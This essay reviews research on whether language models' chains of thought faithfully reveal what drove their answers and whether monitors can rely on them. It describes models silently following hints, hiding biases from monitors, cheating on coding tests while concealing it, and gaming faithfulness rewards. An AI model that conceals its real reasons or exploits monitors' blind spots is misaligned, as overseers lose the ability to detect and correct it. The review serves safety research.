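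Korbak and colleagues want to use the chain of thought as evidence of intent. Models that exploited flaws in their training have written "Let's hack", and a model that obeyed a malicious web page wrote that it was transferring money "because the website instructed me to". An automated monitor can search for such statements and block the action. Emmons and colleagues require only that whenever a model has to reason to carry out a harmful action, the incriminating part of that reasoning appears in a form the monitor can read, so the text doesn't have to record everything the model did internally.

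A proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was produced. Suppose a model claims that 7,387 isn't prime because it equals 83 × 89. The model may have searched for the factors, guessed them or copied them from an answer key, but anyone can confirm the claim by multiplying the two numbers.

A model's statement of its motive, by contrast, can't be verified from the text alone. Suppose a model recommends a supplier "because it has the lowest price". The reader can confirm this from a price list, but the model may have chosen the supplier because of an instruction hidden in the supplier's email. The stated reason would then be true, and even a good reason to choose that supplier, without being the model's reason. One way to test this is to delete the instruction and see whether the recommendation changes.

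### Hint tests

Researchers have used this kind of experiment on chains of thought since 2023, when Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that models often followed cues in the prompt without mentioning them. In one version, the correct option in every worked example was in the same position. A typical hint test has four steps:

1. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
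2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. They count how often the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that, in their tests, when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. A model that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

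Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models and found much higher rates, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rates also depend on the grading method. In related work, Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

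Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model that does not mention a helpful hint may therefore still mention a harmful one.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without misrepresenting the rest of the reasoning. They gave hints to three small models, and in every setting the test classed at least 80% of the switched answers as unfaithful. When they replaced those chains of thought with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one. In those cases the model had relied on a chain of thought that didn't mention the hint.

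The researchers also sampled many chains of thought for each question. With the professor's hint, a small Gemma model mentioned the hint in at least one of 16 attempts almost 90% of the time, while the other two models did so less than 50% of the time. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in metadata or marked with black squares.

Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise with the professor's hint as a sign that the chains of thought are incomplete. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its attempts would reach 89% on this measure, if that rate were the same for every question. A monitor usually has only one chain of thought to read, and it can't report a hint that the chain omits, whatever the reason for the omission. In Chen's study, the chains of thought that omitted the hint were also longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space is unlikely to be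 the whole explanation.

### Writing on after the answer is settled

A chain of thought can also hide the fact that the model has already settled on an answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied this in DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. At many points in each chain of thought, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways:

- They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations.
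- They cut off the reasoning and made the model answer immediately.
- They had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and report which answer it had committed to, if any.

On MMLU, a test that mostly requires recalling facts, the first two methods were accurate from the start, while the model reading the text caught up only later. On the harder GPQA science questions, all three began near chance and improved gradually. The table shows the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy rose and how fast the text-reading model's did. A figure near zero means the answer emerged in the text as it emerged inside the model.

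| Model | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident but keeps writing as if it weren't. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. The probe was already more than 90% confident of the final answer before R1 wrote its first word. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe favoured one answer until R1 wrote that the question was about Python 3, and then both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

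The results for R1 fit the idea that easy questions produce rationalisations and hard ones produce real reasoning. The contrast is weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, whose figure for the hard questions is still about half its figure for the easy ones. A confident model may also have a good reason to keep writing, just as a person who is 90% sure of an answer might still check the other options.

A probe can also pick up what the model has just written. Li and colleagues trained probes to detect steps in a security analysis, and classifiers given only the text did about as well. This is less of a concern for the easy questions in Boppana and colleagues' study, because the probes were accurate before the text indicated an answer.

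Moments of doubt in the text are a better sign of real reasoning, but only a modest one. According to the paper's abstract, backtracking and sudden realisations occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's prediction shifts a lot. In R1's answers to MMLU questions, however, backtracking and realisations made up 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe was confident throughout and 4.5% in the others. The researchers also found no consistent link between when a model expressed doubt and when the probe's prediction changed.

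### Finding the steps that mattered

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, asked whether a reader can tell which steps of a chain of thought made a difference. They define a step's importance as follows:

importance = chance of reaching the same final answer after the step − chance before it

To estimate each chance, they cut the reasoning at that point, had the model continue from there 50 times, and counted how many continuations ended in the original answer. In reinforcement learning, this difference is called the step's advantage. (DeepSeek's training formula used the same word for comparing whole attempts.)

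The main example comes from a competition geometry problem that a model solved correctly. At one point, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and would check again, which had no effect on its chance of reaching the correct answer. Later, it wrote that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. It then found a wrong sign, and its chance rose from about 52% (26 of 50 continuations) to 94% (47 of 50). The second check therefore had an importance of 0.42 and the first had zero, although they read much alike. The second is more specific, which might have been a clue, but a reader couldn't have known how much depended on it.

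Fifty continuations give only a rough estimate of the chance, so comparing two estimates reliably detects only changes of about 28 percentage points or more. Du and colleagues wanted to find changes as small as 10 points. They therefore looked for places where the chance moved from one stable level to another, which let them combine the continuations from many neighbouring steps. They called a step "consequential" if it almost certainly changed the chance by more than 10 points. When they split the continuations in half and repeated the analysis, 97–99% of the consequential steps found in one half held up in the other.

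Only about 2% of the steps that the small model Qwen3-1.7B wrote on mathematics problems were consequential. With its longer "thinking mode" on, the figure was about 0.5%.

A step can have zero measured importance even if the model needs it to reach the answer. If a model always adds 36 and 59 correctly by writing out the columns, its chance of answering 95 is already 100% before it writes anything, so no step can raise it. But if someone replaced the carry with a wrong digit, the model might get the sum wrong. Du and colleagues acknowledge this with a similar example from logic, but they still describe problems with a high chance of success from the first step as "effectively solved before the response begins". The share of such responses rose from 24% to 61% with thinking mode, which may only mean the model had become more reliable at solving these problems in writing.

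The researchers then tested whether other models could find the consequential steps from the text. They prompted four Qwen models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to act as judges, and also trained versions of the same models as critics. Each judge and critic ranked the steps by importance. Its score combined the share of its picks that were consequential with the share of all consequential steps that it picked. Guessing would score about 0.02, and measurement noise limits even a perfect ranking to about 0.6.

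| Reader | Final answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best prompted judge | Correct or wrong | 0.065 |
| Trained critics | Wrong | 0.28–0.30 |
| Trained critics | Correct | 0.065–0.10 |

Judges and critics both did better when the final answer was wrong. In those cases, 55–60% of the steps that the critics ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, close to the highest score possible given the noise. When the answer was correct, only 8–16% were, although 72% was possible. Part of the difference may be that the small models often produced a wrong answer suddenly at the end, where the consequential step is easy to find. The score for correct answers is the relevant one for someone who wants to know how a model found a correct solution.

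Larger critics did little better than small ones, which suggests that much of the information isn't in the text. A different kind of reader might still find more, since all the judges came from the same family as the models that wrote the reasoning, and the study didn't include people. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, though, people also did little better than chance at a similar task.

Du and colleagues also combined their measure with a hint test. They chose 100 posts whose writers asked whether they had behaved badly and whose readers strongly agreed that they had. Qwen3-1.7B sided with the writer 37% of the time when given the post alone, and 95% of the time when the researchers added a line saying that an expert thought the writer was not in the wrong.

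The hint also reduced the share of responses with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%. In one response, the model weighed both sides at length, mentioned the expert, wrote "But I need to make sure" and kept deliberating, though its chance of siding with the author was close to 100% throughout. The response would pass a hint test because it acknowledges the expert, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the deliberation had determined the answer.

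### When the model needs the written steps

Most of these failures involve questions that a model can answer without writing much, as Scott Emmons, Erik Jenner and colleagues pointed out in their 2025 paper *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. Following a hint takes no calculation, but a task with many dependent steps forces the model to write some of them down, where a monitor can read them. In their experiments on such tasks, monitoring was perfect or nearly perfect.

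Korbak and colleagues accept the argument but point out two gaps in it. A model might write down the harmless part of its reasoning and do the harmful part internally. Some dangerous actions may also need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with important tasks.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested the first gap in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They gave models difficult classification tasks, such as choosing among 10 thyroid conditions from a patient's details and lab results. They kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a chain of thought, so it couldn't have settled on the diagnosis before it began to write.

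For each detail, they generated at least 1,000 chains of thought with it in the prompt and 1,000 without it, and calculated:

minimum share influenced = (accuracy with the detail − accuracy without it) / accuracy with the detail

Suppose a model diagnoses a patient correctly 50% of the time when the prompt gives the patient's sex, and 40% of the time when it doesn't. The patient's sex must then have influenced at least 10 of every 50 correct responses, or 20%. If only 1% of the correct responses use it in their reasoning, the reasoning reveals at most a twentieth of the influence. This calculation describes the model's responses overall and can't identify which ones were influenced.

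The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's correct thyroid diagnoses, and a field called "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never used either. The patient's sex and age also had largely unstated effects on another set of medical questions.

Most of the influence of these details must have come in while the model was reasoning, even though the text didn't mention it. The researchers tested whether the model could instead have applied the details at the last moment, after finishing the part of the work that needed writing. They took reasoning written without the detail and found the point where the model had settled on its answer. They then added the detail to the prompt, left the reasoning unchanged and made the model answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14%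 for the thyroxine field.

This is strong evidence against the claim that necessary reasoning is always monitorable, though it comes from harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters. A model could also get full marks on the score simply by claiming that every detail influenced it.

Bürger and colleagues suggest a narrower version of the argument, in which a monitor should be able to detect a factor if the model has to spend many tokens in a row working on it. A model planning a burglary, for example, would probably have to write out the guards' schedule. But a model with a slight preference for male job applicants could write a long and necessary comparison of the applicants' experience without mentioning sex. A model's need to write out its reasoning is therefore a better reason to expect monitors to catch complicated plans than to expect them to catch biases.

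### Solutions, translations and single-language reasoning

When OpenAI's helpful prover needed written steps to find the answer, some of the calculations it showed the verifier must have helped produce that answer. But its reward depended only on the final answer and the verifier's score, so it could also earn more by adding a persuasive line that played no part in the solution or by leaving out an influence that looked bad. Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding a chain of thought for its style may make it less faithful to how the model reached its answer. OpenAI measured whether readers could judge the solutions but did not measure faithfulness.

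A reader also can't tell from the sneaky prover's solutions whether an error was deliberate. A careful reader who notices the false claim that 5 × 9 = 36 knows only that the solution is wrong.

The necessity argument doesn't apply to a translated proof, because the translator receives the solver's answer before it writes anything. Kim and Lee's translator almost always kept that answer, so almost none of the steps it wrote could count as consequential by Du and colleagues' measure.

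A language-consistency reward applies to the reasoning the model uses to find its answer, so the necessity argument holds as well as it does for ordinary reasoning. If the model has to work out a plan in writing, a Ukrainian user may now be able to read it. But the reward does not reward the model for including anything it would otherwise have left out. If the patient's sex influenced a diagnosis, the reasoning could omit that influence in Ukrainian just as easily as in English.

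## Training the answer to depend on the written reasoning

Training a model to give correct answers and readable text doesn't reward it for mentioning that a patient's sex influenced its diagnosis. Rewarding agreement between the reasoning and the answer doesn't help, because the judge reads only the text. In 2026, several research teams tried to train the link between the reasoning and the answer directly. Some rewarded reasoning that let a reader predict how the model would answer if the question changed. Others altered the reasoning and rewarded the model if its original answer then became less likely.

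### Reasoning that predicts behaviour

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models so that a second model, the simulator, could predict their behaviour from their reasoning. The main version has five steps, and the researchers repeat the last four for up to six rounds:

1. The researchers prepare two versions of a two-option question, one with a cue such as a professor's opinion and one without it.
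2. The model answers both versions.
3. The simulator reads the model's reasoning and answer for the version with the cue, then predicts its answer to the other version. The reasoning scores 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. If the reasoning scores 0, the model rewrites it to state the cue's influence, trying up to 10 times until the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the failed reasoning less likely. It weights each example by whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, compared with a prediction from the answer alone.

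Suppose the professor favours B and the model answers B. If the model would have answered A without that cue, its reasoning has to reveal the cue's influence for the simulator to predict A. If it would have answered B anyway, attributing its answer to the cue would mislead the simulator. The model therefore can't earn the reward by citing the cue every time.

With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the simulator's score rose by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions about ethics, law and logic. The score is the geometric mean of how often the simulator detects an influenced answer and how often it clears an uninfluenced one. On the logic questions, the share of influenced answers the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

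In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut, and the user adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, the model called the act minor and answered "no" without mentioning the user's opinion. After training, it still deferred to the user but said so in its reasoning. It reasoned that the act was inconsiderate and that it would answer "yes", then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered "no".

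The method worked much less well on other kinds of change. When the researchers altered questions more generally, such as by swapping "most" for "least", predictions improved by only about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets that gain came from the model's answers rather than its reasoning. For cues that argue against an option, such as a code comment marking it as incorrect, the score rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues that favour an option.

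Training usually lowered accuracy by 1 or 2 points. Hase and Potts suspect that adding a reward for correctness would prevent this, but they didn't test it.

A correct prediction shows that the text contains information about the model's behaviour, but doesn't show that the text produced the answer. The model learned many of its admissions from reasoning it had rewritten after answering.

In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of influences, including extra medical evidence and incentives to deceive. In one of their three methods, a language model checks from the final answer whether the added text had its intended effect. It separately checks whether the reasoning openly cites that text and commits to the same outcome. The model in training earns 4 points if both checks pass, loses 2 if only one does, and gets 0 if neither does.

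This reward does not depend on what the model would have done without the added text. It also gives an openly deceptive answer 4 points and an ordinary honest one 0, so it could make deception more common as well as easier to detect.

Fu and colleagues measured the results more carefully. Suppose a model gives the suggested answer 50% of the time with the added text and 20% of the time without it. The text must have caused at least 60% of those answers. If a monitor flags 70% of them, the flagged answers may include every answer the text caused, or only half. They therefore reported scores based on both the upper and the lower limit.

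Across three models, three monitors and three training methods, the upper score rose in all 27 comparisons, by 0.01 to 30.5 points, and the lower score rose in 26. Fu and colleagues say these gains do not establish that the reasoning became more faithful.

### Scrambling or dropping steps

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, rewarded answers that depend on the order of the reasoning. The name stands for "causality reward on scrambled CoTs", and the reward works as follows:

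1. A program splits the reasoning behind a correct answer into lines and puts them in two new random orders.
2. A frozen copy of the starting model calculates how likely the answer is after the original reasoning and after each scrambled version.
3. The reasoning's score is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after the original text, minus the same average for the scrambled versions.
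4. The program ranks all the correct attempts at a problem by this score. The top attempt gets a bonus, the bottom one gets an equal penalty, and the others fall at even intervals between them. Wrong answers get neither.

If a one-token answer has a probability of 80% after the original text and 20% after both scrambled versions, the score is ln 0.8 − ln 0.2 = 1.39. If scrambling makes no difference, the score is zero.

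Earlier tests of dependence cut the reasoning short or inserted errors, which changes the information in it. Yu, Chen and colleagues found that models exploit them when the tests are used as rewards. Models that earned a bonus when a cut changed their answer or made it less likely averaged 350 tokens of reasoning or fewer, compared with 1,890 for a model trained with the outcome reward alone. No more than 30% of their chains of thought derived the final answer. With so little reasoning to rely on, these models may have been partly guessing, which would make their answers easier to change. A model that earned the bonus when an inserted error changed its answer corrected itself less often, because catching the error would have meant losing the bonus.

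The main experiments trained Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, on two kinds of puzzle. The table shows its accuracy on 500 puzzles of five other kinds, how often it followed hints, and how often its reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer.

| Training | Correct answers | Hints followed | Influential hints acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0% | 10.6% | 20.2% |
| Outcome reward | 41.8% | 13.9% | 18.8% |
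| Bonus if cutting the reasoning changes the answer | 34.2% | 15.4% | 4.8% |
| Bonus if an inserted error changes the answer | 43.0% | 15.9% | 16.1% |
| Bonus if another model can derive the answer from the text | 43.8% | 10.6% | 13.3% |
| CRoS | 46.8% | 21.8% | 34.0% |

CRoS had the highest accuracy, although its 3-point lead over the next method amounts to only 15 puzzles and could be due to chance. At the standard difficulty, it did no better than the outcome reward on new puzzles of the two kinds used in training.

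After training, the model acknowledged hints more often, but it also followed them twice as often. If the last two columns describe the same questions, the share of questions on which it followed a hint without saying so rose from about 8% to 14%. The trained model also refused fewer unanswerable questions. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that relies more on its reasoning is more easily swayed by whatever enters that reasoning.

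The frozen copy calculates the probabilities, so the reward measures whether the starting model would depend on the order of the steps, but the model in training may reach its answer in another way.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, proposed a simpler reward, which the model earns if removing one random step changes its answer. Careful reasoning can go unrewarded under this rule. If a model adds 36 and 59 in columns and then checks the result another way, removing one step shouldn't change the answer. The evidence for the method is also weak. Basu and Chakraborty trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 200 problems and reported only its average reward, which doesn't show whether its answers became more accurate or more dependent on the steps.

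### Changing the update instead of the reward

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, kept an ordinary outcome reward and changed how training updates the model. They wanted information from the prompt to reach the answer through the reasoning, without a direct shortcut. They describe three properties that faithful reasoning needs:

- Sufficiency: the reasoning leaves little uncertainty about the answer.
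- Completeness: once the reasoning is known, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer.
- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

The most successful of the four methods, CoT Gradient, runs the model as usual, but only the positions of the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the weight update. The prompt and the answer still affect the calculation. Two other methods weaken the direct route from prompt to answer. One blocks the answer's access to the prompt during the update, and the other blocks only the learning signal along that route. The fourth disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt.

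In the first experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters solved arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. After ordinary training, the model followed the guess without reliably mentioning it. All four methods made the model mention the guess more often, and CoT Gradient also made it considerably more accurate when the guess was wrong.

Jia and colleagues counted the guess as mentioned whenever the guessed number appeared in the reasoning, so a model that follows the guess can pass by writing its answer there. *CASE* (2026), another paper on training for faithfulness, similarly warns that if training forces the reasoning alone to determine the answer from the start, the model may reveal the answer in the reasoning.

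A second test gives better evidence. The researchers changed the guess in either the prompt or the reasoning and measured how much the answer shifted. With ordinary training, the prompt increasingly had the larger effect. With CoT Gradient and the two blocking methods, the reasoning had about as much effect as the prompt, or more.

The second experiment gave models faulty code and rewarded them for passing a set of visible tests. With every method, the models learned to pass nearly all of the visible tests by writing tables of the expected outputs, but they passed only about 32% of hidden tests. After ordinary training, their reasoning almost never revealed this cheating. With three of the four methods it often did, but the models continued to cheat.

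The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics without any hints and added wrong hints afterwards. CoT Gradient matched the accuracy of ordinary training, and both models followed the hints about equally often. The rate at which the model explicitly acknowledged the hints fell over the course of ordinary training but held steady with CoT Gradient. This is the study's clearest sign that the effect extends beyond the training task.

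However, a model can rely heavily on its written reasoning and still leave out something important. In a comparison of two existing models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged 89.4% of the hints that changed its answer, versus 54.3% for a distilled DeepSeek model. But hiding the reasoning shifted the DeepSeek model's answers more than Qwen3-8B's.

### Reasoning that singles out its own output

The rewards from Hase and Potts and from Fu and colleagues require someone to choose the influences in advance. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, use a more general reward based on mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning tells a reader about the output beyond what the prompt already does. The model makes several attempts at a prompt, and each attempt earns:

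reward = [ln(probability of its output after its own reasoning) − ln(average probability of that output after every attempt's reasoning)] / length of the output

Suppose one of four attempts produces a one-token output that has a probability of 90% after that attempt's reasoning and 10% after the reasoning from each of the other three. The average is 30%, so the reward is ln(0.9 / 0.3) = 1.10. If the output is equally likely after all four pieces of reasoning, the reward is zero. A model that always answers 95 to 36 + 59 would therefore get no reward for that answer, however well it explained the sum.

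The method also caps the reward for the most informative quarter of attempts, so that training concentrates on the rest. It limits how far the model can change what it outputs after a given piece of reasoning, because otherwise the model could earn the reward by inventing a private code.

In the first test, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter reasoning. This lowered a judge's rating of its monitorability on graduate-level science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the token savings. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss. Anwar and colleagues report that accuracy on mathematics and general knowledge stayed the same or improved.

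The second test used a coding model that mostly cheated on its tests and concealed this in its reasoning.

| Training | Cheating solutions | Correct solutions | Cheating that the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The limit prevented most of the false alarms and led to many more correct solutions, but the monitor still missed over 60% of the remaining cheating. Much of the improvement came from a change in the model's behaviour. The old model also wrote more correct code when the researchers gave it the new model's reasoning, so the training seems to have led the new model to produce reasoning that the old model could already turn into working programs.

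There is less evidence that answers came to depend more on the text. Under Du and colleagues' measure, the share of science responses with at least one consequential step rose from 37.4% to 41.9% for the shortened model, but the margins of error overlap widely. The reasoning also grew by nearly half, so there were more places where the test could detect one.

### A reward without a control

A test that removes reasoning can mistake a need for *some* text for a need for *that* text. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, ran into this problem when they trained Qwen3-8B to follow a group conversation and decide whether to speak or stay silent. The right choice was to speak only about 13% of the time. The model earned:

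reward = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dependence)

"Correct" is 1 if the decision is right and 0 if it is wrong. "Dependence" is 1 if cutting the reasoning short changes the decision and 0 if it doesn't.

The dependence bonus didn't make the model's decisions more dependent on its reasoning, and it didn't clearly improve them. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the quality of the decisions was 0.536 before training, 0.520 after training for correctness alone and 0.549 after training with the bonus. These differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

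The reward did not control for the presence of text. When the original model had to decide without reasoning, it spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Cutting the reasoning therefore pushes the model towards speaking, whatever the missing part contained. When Mendi and Bent replaced the missing reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, even more decisions changed.

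Suppose the model reasons that nobody needs help and stays silent. If it speaks when its reasoning is cut short, the reward counts this as dependence. The control runs the model again with filler in place of the reasoning. If the model speaks after the filler but stays silent after the first half of its real reasoning, the content made a difference. If it speaks in both cases, that half had no measurable effect. With this control, the researchers found that the content of the original model's reasoning influenced its decisions, but only modestly.

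Mendi and Bent suggest that a model could raise its reward by depending on the presence of reasoning, regardless of what the reasoning said. This explains why the reward is poor, but they did not show that their trained model had learned to depend on reasoning in this way. Another likely cause of the failure is that training compares eight attempts at the same decision. If all eight make the same mistake, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.

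Unlike cutting steps, scrambling and mutual information partly avoid this flaw, because they compare the original reasoning with other reasoning instead of with missing text.

### Whether shorter reasoning is less faithful

Long reasoning takes a lot of compute, so developers also train models to use fewer tokens. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried three ways to do this on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters: setting a hard token limit, putting a target length in the prompt, and rewarding attempts that were shorter than others at the same problem.

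They measured faithfulness by how much the reasoning helped other models predict the trained model's answer to a similar case:

gain = (accuracy with the reasoning − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If the reasoning raises the accuracy of the predictions from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%.

The gain fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the models' answers became less consistent. One model originally predicted diabetes almost entirely from a patient's glucose level, and its explanations stated this. After training, its explanations still named glucose as the main factor, but its predictions no longer followed glucose reliably. The gain fell from 76.7% to 11.8%, because an explanation can't help a reader predict answers that vary at random. The loss isn't inevitable, since in one setting Qwen3-8B's reasoning became 65% shorter while the gain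 rose from 29.8% to 33.1%.

Monitors could still detect when a model had tailored its answer to the user's views, even after its reasoning had shrunk by up to 70%. A model can admit this in one sentence. Under the tightest length target, it became much harder to detect the influence of misleading remarks in medical questions, such as a claim about what most colleagues believe. The models either stopped mentioning the remark or presented it as support for their own conclusion.

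The size of this loss depended more on how much training had shortened a model's reasoning than on the reasoning's final length, so a developer can't choose one safe length for every model.

### Leaving the reasoning alone or training it

One policy is to reward only the presented solution and leave the reasoning alone, as Kim and Lee do with their translator. The main argument is that penalising unwanted content in a model's reasoning can teach the model to stop writing it down. The failed rewards are another argument, because when models were tested on whether their answers depended on the written reasoning, they responded by writing less useful text.

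But reasoning can change even when nobody rewards it directly. In experiments by Jia and colleagues, ordinary outcome training made hints less visible, and pressure to be brief can remove information a monitor needs. Korbak and colleagues warn that training the visible output may also affect the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues therefore argue that developers should keep protecting the reasoning from direct pressure but add a separate training stage for monitorability.

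Developers have not kept strictly to the first policy, as DeepSeek's language reward and Anthropic's training of its earlier models show.

The case for training the reasoning depends on which test provides the reward. CoT Gradient and the mutual-information reward don't use a judge to decide what the reasoning should say, so the model has no particular monitor to satisfy. Anwar and colleagues also found no meaningful increase in GPT-OSS-120B's ability to control what it wrote in its reasoning after their training, once they accounted for length. By contrast, Hase and Potts reward admissions that satisfy a particular simulator, and Fu and colleagues reward those that satisfy a judge. These methods can produce large gains on the influences that researchers choose, but a model may learn to recognise those influences and admit only to them.

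A developer who trains a model to admit what influenced its answers also can no longer treat those admissions as independent evidence. If a model has learned to mention professors' opinions, testing it with another professor's opinion reveals little about what else it leaves out. Hase and Potts kept six kinds of cue out of training for this reason, and the method still worked on them. Its limits appeared with cues that argued against an option, so a useful test has to include influences that differ in kind from those used in training.
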